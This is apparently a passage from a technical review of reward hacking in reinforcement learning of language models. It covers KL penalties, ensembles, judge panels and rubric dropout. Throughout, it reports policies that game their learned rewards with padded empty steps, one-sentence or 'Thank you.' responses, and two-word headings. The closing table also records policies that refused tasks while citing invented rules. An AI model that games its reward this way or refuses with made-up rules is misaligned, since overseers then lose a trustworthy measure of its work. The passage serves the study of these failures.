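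The LLM judge caused no measurable harm, although Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to hack it. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from a single run in which the judge only identified the features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from that list. The judge did not have to decide whether the explanation was good, which is the difficult part of judging open-ended answers.

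### Damage that varied between replications

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the first set of runs in a formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

The formula estimates damage as β × s × u, where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with unequal rewards. Damage is the loss in final true score compared with the average from training on the true score. The coefficient β was 1.81 for rewards that were too high on average and 0.77 for those that were too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. This close match doesn't show that the formula can predict damage, because both values of β were fitted to these same runs.

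In repeat experiments with different software and hardware, β fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Damage from the sufficiency proxy was between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original two. The damage was positive in all ten runs and larger than two standard errors in seven, so its direction replicated much better than its size. Changes to numerical precision, the number of trainable weights and the amount of training didn't explain the difference.

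In some cases, the damage depended on the starting policy. With Phi-3.5-mini, extra fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved the starting policy, and damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. None of the trained models had more than about 4 billion parameters, and all the damage measurements come from explaining access decisions. A further test used real public access rules, but the task was so easy that even the true score gave every response in a group the same reward in 85 of 150 steps. The model therefore learned too little for any damage to be measured.

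## The KL penalty

The usual protection against a reward model's errors is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. A developer can apply it without knowing what the errors are, but it therefore penalizes improvements as well as exploits. Several of the runs that collapsed had a KL penalty. The coefficient was 0.1 in the run that ended in padded solutions, 0.01 in the run that ended in a two-word heading, and 0.001 in the run that ended in "Thank you."

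### From tokens to a whole response

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. For the token y_t that the policy wrote, the training code calculates

k_t = log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt and y_<t is the response so far. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

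k_1 + k_2 + … + k_T = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of this sum over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative, although individual terms can be. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, and the reference model gives them 0.01, 0.4 and 0.5. The terms are 4.50, 0.69 and −0.69, which add up to 4.50 nats. With β = 0.01, the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.045.

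PPO training for RLHF usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues used for their judges and policies, the penalty is a separate term from the advantages, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward but not the penalty. This can make the penalty much weaker than its coefficient suggests. Suppose seven responses in a group earn 0.97 and one earns 1.00. Subtracting a penalty of 0.07 from the best response's reward would more than cancel its lead of 0.03. But normalization increases the lead to 3.02, so a separate penalty of 0.07 has little effect.

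### Gold scores at a given distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gold score changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. (This is a different team from the one that studied padded solutions.) Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters that answered general instructions, not reasoning models.

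The researchers used either PPO or best-of-n sampling to optimise the proxy score. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This involves no training, but the distribution of chosen responses still differs from the policy's ordinary distribution, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

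With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for two fitted coefficients, the curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The score of the starting policy counts as 0. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the second formula gives:

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
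|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 150 | −0.03 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, which makes the peak later and higher. Policy size mattered less, since the 6B policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2B one.

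One question in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a confused description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, though, and the gold score for this one was higher again for the best of 30,000.

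The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the researchers varied the penalty's weight. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy settle at a certain distance, but a run without one had the same gold score when it passed that distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping. In the illustrative table, a penalty that holds the policy at 20 nats gives a gold score of 1.79, and so does stopping an unpenalised run there. If the penalty is too weak and the policy settles at 100 nats, most of the gain in gold score is lost.

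The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance, widening the gap between proxy and gold scores. A plausible reason is that a penalised policy has to get as much proxy score as it can from each nat, and exploits can raise the score without moving the policy far. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also can't explain why PPO's built-in limit on how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

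KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling at a similar gold score. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing it.

### What the penalty can stop

The KL penalty for an exploit is larger when the reference model was less likely to produce it. If the reference model begins one response in 1,000 with a certain phrase, a policy that always begins with it has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from that phrase alone. The next table compares this with other changes. A drift of 0.01 nats per token is small, about the same as changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 57% and 43%.

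| Change | KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.001 | Cost at β = 0.01 | Cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always using an opener with probability 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Always giving one response with probability 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 2.07 |
| Drift of 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens | 3 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Drift of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

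A penalty of 0.07 won't stop the model from using the opener if it raises the reward from 0 to 1. But the penalty for drift over 10,000 tokens cancels the whole reward for a right answer, even if the drift is only a change of style or more frequent checking of intermediate results.

A summed penalty can give a short exploit a higher net reward than honest work. In the run by Zhao and colleagues, the judge accepted the two-word heading about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the reference model gave this complete response a probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.01, the exploit would still score 0.90 − 0.21 = 0.69, while a policy that solved every problem in 10,000 tokens, with the drift from the table, would score 1 − 1 = 0. Responses in Zhao and colleagues' run were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the penalty on an honest attempt would have been much smaller, but it grows with the length of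 the trace.

The best possible policy under the penalty has a simple form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r / β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An exploit that earns 1 where everything else earns 0 therefore has its odds multiplied by exp(1 / β). For an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000, this gives:

- at β = 0.01, virtually every response
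- at β = 0.1, about 96 per cent of responses
- at β = 0.2, about 13 per cent of responses

A coefficient of 0.2 would limit this exploit. But it would equally limit a correct solution that the reference model finds once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning is supposed to make such solutions common.

The penalty works best against responses that the reference model would almost never write, but the policy is unlikely to find those by chance. A million samples from the reference model probably won't include an exploit with a probability much below one in a million. An exploit with a probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of only 13.8 nats, or 0.14 at β = 0.01. To reach a rarer exploit, training has to go through intermediate responses that already receive a higher reward than the usual ones.

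Padding can develop gradually in this way, and the penalty for it is surprisingly small. The reference model's probabilities are conditioned on the policy's own text, and language models tend to continue a pattern. After fifty empty steps, the reference model is likely to predict another. In the padded solution, an empty step added about 0.13 to the reward. With the coefficient of 0.1, such a step increases the reward net of the penalty as long as it adds less than 1.3 nats to the KL divergence, which is easy once the repetition has begun.

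### Errors with heavy tails

All these examples have a reward of at most 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail more completely if a few responses can earn enormous rewards by mistake. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and examine how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

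In their proof, the policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and only occasionally gives a hugely overrated response. Suppose, for example, that the reference model's chance of an error above x is x⁻³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ˣ (a light tail). If the policy gives responses with errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases, or above 100,000 in 0.01 per cent, its average reward rises by at least about 10 points.

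| Size of error | Share of responses | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Over 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence needed to exploit a larger error shrinks towards zero if the error has a heavy tail, but stays the same if the tail is light, because the larger error is then so improbable. Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality has a light tail, these policies are hardly better than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training both the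 reward and the KL divergence would more likely keep growing.

They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. An automated search for high-scoring sequences also found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the best sequence found in 1 per cent of its responses would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

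Light tails aren't enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad responses but large errors on mediocre ones, half of them too high and half too low. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated mediocre responses, although the reward model is right on average at every level of quality.

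This explanation fits the reasoning cases better than heavy tails do. An accept-or-reject judge's verdict, a PRM's lowest step score and a rubric score between 0 and 1 all have an upper limit, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. Policies still hacked all three. Each exploit gained at most one point, but the reference model produced it, or something close to it, often enough that the KL penalty was small.

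### Other ways to measure distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy gets. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, average speed is a proxy for short journeys. The two correlate under normal driving, but they can stop correlating when a policy is trained on speed.

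Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which for a response is

χ² = average of (π / π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes making rare responses more likely. Always using the opener with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a χ² of 999. In the heavy-tailed example, replacing the error above 1,000 with the rarer one above 100,000 lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 but raises χ² from about 100,000 to about 10 million.

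Chi-squared also allows a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't capture then has a variance of 1 − r², and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average can't fall by more than the square root of (1 − r²) · χ². It follows that

gain in true reward ≥ r · (gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − r²) · χ²)

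With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the lower bound is −0.2, so an increase is not guaranteed. A better proxy therefore needs less regularization, as Laidlaw and colleagues also conclude.

Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to compare the states that the policies reach, as well as their choices in each state. This matters in driving, where a slight turn of the wheel can take the car somewhere completely different. For a language model, the token terms already sum to the divergence between whole responses, so the switch to chi-squared is the more important change. Laidlaw and colleagues report higher true reward with their method than with the usual penalty in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. Chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to the choice of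 coefficient.

Long traces would be a problem for this penalty because chi-squared compounds across tokens, while KL adds. A drift of 0.01 nats per token corresponds to a chi-squared of roughly 0.02. If the drift is the same at every token, 10,000 tokens give 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86. The square root of this number is far larger than any possible gain in reward, so the guarantee gives no useful bound for a reasoning model whose whole style has shifted slightly.

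Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, drop the idea of distance from the starting policy. They argue that the policy should stay where the reward model has training data, and that a KL penalty restricts it inside that region as well as outside. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its own training responses. If this output gives a token zero probability, the token counts as unsupported, and training assigns it the lowest possible value. The values of supported tokens stay as they were once the policy has stopped using unsupported ones. (A language model rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cut-off.)

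To test the idea, Dai and colleagues compared responses from RLHF training with responses from the initial model. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91 per cent of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10 per cent when some tokens were unsupported. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues report less overoptimization with their method than with the others they tested.

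This should help with errors on unfamiliar text, but many exploits in reasoning training consist of familiar text. An ordinary opening phrase is common in any collection of solutions, so every token of it may count as supported. The method may also be too strict for long traces. If one token in 10,000 is unsupported by accident, only about 37 per cent of 10,000-token traces contain no unsupported tokens.

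### Penalties in reasoning training

Many researchers train reasoning models without a KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves it out to encourage exploration. Liu and colleagues left it out for both their reasoning judges and the policies because they found no improvement with it. Another reason to omit it is that a long trace can incur a large penalty even when the policy has changed in useful ways, such as by checking and backtracking more, which the reference model seldom did.

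Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest judge without reasoning, a 14B model, with KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking with every coefficient. They note that this agrees with the earlier finding of Gao and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at the same KL divergence, while Liu and colleagues compared them over the course of training. A penalty that worked like early stopping should have preserved more of the gold score by the end of training, so these coefficients were apparently too small to stop the policy before the gold score fell.

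Neither experiment shows how the penalty works on long traces. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote traces of at most 2,048 tokens. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to at most about 20 nats over such a trace, compared with 320 over a trace of 32,000 tokens, so the same coefficient could have a much stronger effect on a reasoning model. To isolate the penalty's effect on reward hacking, researchers would have to train on long traces with the same reward model and several coefficients, then compare gold scores at equal KL divergence. Comparing final accuracy under an answer key would show only whether the penalty slows learning.

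Existing runs with learned rewards don't settle the question, because they differ in more than the penalty. Huang and colleagues, for example, used no penalty with either xVerify or the judge that their policy hacked, so the difference between those runs came from the judge. Some researchers combine a small penalty with an ensemble of reward models, so a penalty that is too weak on its own may still help as part of a larger defence.

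When the reward contains random errors, the KL penalty can cause a lasting loss of accuracy rather than just slower learning. Gupta and Joshi explain that training with the penalty settles at an equilibrium that depends on J, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers. Longer training therefore doesn't necessarily make up for the noise.

The formula for the best policy shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time:

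| Coefficient β | Accuracy with a perfect check (J = 1) | Accuracy with noise (J = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 35% |
| 0.1 | Over 99% | 86% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The loss in this simple calculation disappears at the small coefficients common in reasoning training. But the calculation assumes that the policy can make right answers more likely without changing anything else. A real update also changes the probabilities of many other tokens, and the KL penalty counts all of those changes.

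The experimental evidence is also hard to interpret. In the study that combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of epochs, random errors lowered final scores, but the training also lacked clipping, which limits the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test improved the noisy run by about 6 points, so the missing clipping caused some of the loss. The fixed training budget may have caused some of the rest.

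## Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble of reward models is meant to provide some information about where a reward model is wrong, which the KL penalty lacks. A developer trains several reward models for the same task and scores every response with all of them. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will get lower scores from the others, and the developer can account for that disagreement in the training reward. Mistakes that all the models share don't show up as disagreement, so a policy can still exploit them.

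### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R_1, …, R_k into one reward:

mean: (R_1 + … + R_k) / k

minimum: min(R_1, …, R_k)

variance penalty: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose three models give a bad response scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.63 and the variance is 0.14, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 0.56. The table compares this response with an honest one that all three models score at 0.6, and with another bad one that all three overrate.

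| Rule | Honest (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Bad, one model notices (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Bad, no model notices (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

When one model detects the fault, the mean still ranks the bad response above the honest one, but the other two rules reverse the order. When no model detects it, the variance is zero and all three rules give 0.90. The minimum would also penalise a good response just as heavily if the two scores of 0.9 were right and the 0.1 was the mistake.

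The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. If the same models scored out of 10, their scores would be 9, 9 and 1, with a variance of 14.2, and the reward would be −0.78, lower than any of the three scores. A λ that suits one set of reward models can therefore be much too strong or too weak for another. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores.

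The loss used to train reward models on preference pairs ignores any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so the models in an ensemble can differ by such a constant. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 5 points higher than the others', an ensemble that takes the minimum score never uses that model's, whatever the model has learned. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

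### Ensembles trained on simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues followed the design of the scaling-law experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human annotators. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that answered general instructions in at most 256 tokens, so these experiments involved no long reasoning traces. Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They shared training data and differed only in the starting values of their last layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

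In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy labels (the abstract gives 70). When the members' scores were combined using the minimum or a variance penalty, the gold score did not fall even at n = 12,500, but with the mean it fell when the labels were noisy. All five members had learned from the same wrong labels, so the ensemble can't have corrected those labels as a second annotator might. It presumably averaged out differences in how each network had fitted them.

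PPO was harder to control. Taking the ensemble's minimum or penalizing its variance reduced the fall in the gold score, but Coste and colleagues prevented the fall only when they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Under PPO, the ensemble therefore helped mainly by making a weak KL penalty sufficient.

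With noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on their mean, which suggests that the policy moved towards responses that some members overrated. Under the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 per cent. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. The gains remained when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

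The design leaves out an important kind of error, which is bias in the labels themselves. The labels came from the gold model, so a reward model could be wrong only by failing to imitate it. If human annotators are biased towards long answers, every member of the ensemble can learn that bias from the data. In this experiment, the same bias in the gold model would have counted as true quality.

### Members with different pretraining

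Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and asked how much an ensemble's members need to differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds. A fine-tuning ensemble combined five that shared one pretrained model, as the members in Coste and colleagues' experiments did.

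On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed almost identically. The largest ones agreed with human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, and their agreement fell further as a policy was trained against one of them. The preference data determine how a reward model scores typical responses, but its scores for unusual ones depend partly on chance.

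In best-of-n selection of the Reddit summaries, those chosen using a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the initial policy's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a larger T5 reward model. The win rate was 87.3 per cent for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90 per cent for a pretraining ensemble, both of which averaged their members' scores.

During PPO training, the T5 evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most often with single reward models. It was also common with fine-tuning ensembles, but occurred with pretraining ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on the preference data, detected more hacking than the T5 evaluator. The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors.

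The combination rule mattered less here than in the simulated experiments, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. That may explain much of the difference between the two papers, since Coste and colleagues got their main results with far smaller models and, in many runs, noisier labels.

### Errors that every member shares

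Eisenstein and colleagues also found five behaviours that policies learned despite the pretraining ensembles. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong. A dialogue policy formatted about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.

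List-writing is the weakest evidence that ensembling can't help. Only three of the policies trained on individual members wrote lists that often, and the ensemble in this comparison averaged its members' scores. Using the minimum score instead might have limited list-writing if the other members rewarded lists less. For length, copying and the missing numbers, the policies trained on individual members all changed in the same direction, so no way of combining the scores is likely to have made much difference.

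An ensemble's disagreement is most informative near the boundary between good and bad responses. Far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose three reward models add 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 points for every 100 tokens of padding. With 2,000 tokens of padding, the lowest of the three scores rises by 1.6 points, and it keeps rising with each further token. A variance penalty eventually stops the growth, because the variance grows with the square of the padding's length, but with λ = 0.5 the penalized score keeps rising until there are 37,500 tokens of padding.

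Dai and colleagues, who proposed keeping the policy close to the reward model's training data, later used ensembles as baselines. They trained Alpaca-7B against ensembles of four reward models, each with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and combined the scores by taking the minimum or applying the variance penalty. They report that most of their baselines still over-optimised, and they attribute the ensembles' failures to consistent overestimates of unfamiliar responses. The test favours their own method, but the result agrees with the earlier findings. The tasks were again general instructions, not reasoning problems.

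### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble multiplies the memory and computation that scoring requires. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead used one network with three output layers, or heads, that each produce a score, and took the lowest score as the reward. The policy and reward model had 1.3 billion parameters each, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Averaged over three seeds, the three-headed model reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. It also needed one epoch of reward-model training instead of three.

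This design depends on taking the minimum of the heads' scores. Each head is a linear function of the same features, so the mean of three heads is just another linear head, and an ensemble that used the mean would score responses exactly as a single reward model could. The heads also share any error in those features. The heads' good result is less surprising because the three separate reward models they were compared with were a fine-tuning ensemble, the less diverse kind. Ahmed and colleagues say they chose three members because earlier work had found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had reported a clear gain from a fourth.

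Other designs fall between these two. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a shared model, resisted hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one. Scoring a response then takes no more compute than with a single model. According to *UMM-RM*, the averaged model is more reliable on unfamiliar responses. But averaging leaves no separate scores, so a developer can't take the minimum or penalise disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues note that WARM applies only to fine-tuning ensembles, so it lacks the extra diversity that made pretraining ensembles work better.

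### Nine judges and two votes

A developer who uses prompted judges can choose models from different companies, and so get judges with different pretraining without paying to pretrain them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent the judges on such a panel are of each other. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

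The effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With uncorrelated errors, nine judges are worth nine votes. If they always err together, they are worth one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

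The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's error rates, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

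Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because a judge counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of annotators. But differences in annotator disagreement explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap, or 13.5 per cent when the items were divided more finely. The figure of two votes may be too high for training, because Kohli used fixed questions, whereas a policy in training would move towards responses that the whole panel overrates. Correlated errors also weaken panels that only provide a gold score, such as the three models that checked the rubric judges.

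As of October 2026, Gupta and Joshi list judge aggregation as untested in reinforcement learning. They cite one method, CARE, which models the influences that judges share. CARE beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the empty responses that fool single judges, but it too has been tested only on fixed responses.

Tiwari and colleagues proposed combining PRMs to score reasoning traces but did not train a policy on the combination. Its success would depend partly on the scoring rules. PRMs that only check for wrong steps would give the maximum score to a response consisting of one harmless opening sentence, however many were combined. Adding a PRM that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer might help, because that sentence does not make a correct answer more likely.

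### Changing the rubric at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep a single judge and vary which rubric criteria count toward the reward. (This is a different team from the one behind *Rubric Armor*.) At each training step, their method drops a random share of the criteria but keeps at least three. It uses the same criteria for every response in a GRPO group, since otherwise a response could score higher because its criteria were easier. They describe this as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra calls to the judge.

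Qwen3 models were trained on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table shows average gold scores (%) between steps 400 and 600 on two benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA.

| Policy | Task | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
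| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the gold score in these comparisons, but each condition had only one run, and the better dropout rate changed from row to row. In the 8B science runs, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the gold judge rejected fell from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent when half the criteria were dropped, while the reward on the full rubric stayed about the same. In a wider test on the medical task, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

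The method slows the damage but does not stop it. In science, the 8B policy's gold score peaked near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points to about 46 per cent with the full rubric and by 16.4 points to about 53 per cent with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5 per cent, a much larger benefit than dropout provided. A developer needs a gold judge to find that peak, and here the gold judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

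Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call intuition and not an established mechanism. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping criteria shrinks every response's average lead by the same factor, so an exploit that gives a response a lead under the full rubric still gives it one on average. But that lead is noisier if it comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two responses both lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The training signal in favour of narrow exploits is therefore less reliable.

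Dropping criteria independently does not stop a trick that satisfies many of them at once, because the trick's signal is as steady as that of a response that is better all round. Late in the full-rubric runs, many responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can meet several criteria about structure together. A variant called block dropout addresses part of the problem by removing similarly worded criteria as a unit. If two criteria test the same thing, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes both only a quarter of the time, while block dropout does so half the time. Block dropout gave higher gold scores than independent dropout on both tasks and at all three model sizes. Neither version adds criteria that the rubric lacks, and if the judge accepts vague answers on every criterion, dropping some of them leaves the same weakness in the rest.

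## What longer reasoning changes

Policies that hacked a learned reward sometimes produced much longer outputs than before training and sometimes much shorter ones. The table compares the main cases and gives each policy's size in billions of parameters.

| Case | What the reward read | What the policy learned | Length | What revealed it | What the developers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 1.5B | Every step (scores summed) and the answer | To add empty steps | Grew | Accuracy fell | Clip and Delta |
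| Tiwari and colleagues, 1.5B | Every step (lowest score) | To write one opening sentence | Shrank | Accuracy fell to zero | No repair in training |
| Cheng and colleagues, 7B | Every step (lowest score) | To write "Thank you." or nothing | Shrank | Accuracy fell | An answer key for a tenth of the problems |
| Zhao and colleagues, 7B | Response and reference answer | To write a two-word heading | Shrank | Length dropped, KL divergence surged | Retraining the judge |
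| Huang and colleagues, 7B | Answer and reference answer | To write one symbol or a long meaningless string | Either | Gold score fell | A judge that gives its verdict directly |
| *MiniMax-M1*, 456B | Response to a general task | To write more than the task needed | Grew | Length rose without gains in task success | Recalibrating the judge |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 671B | Final summary only | Unclear | Not reported | Programming got worse | Fewer steps with the reward |
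| Liu, Yu and colleagues, 4B to 8B | Response | To refuse, citing invented rules | Not reported | People read the responses | Larger judges, rubrics, new prompts |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 7B | Response and rubric | To list more items | Grew | Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy | A stronger judge |
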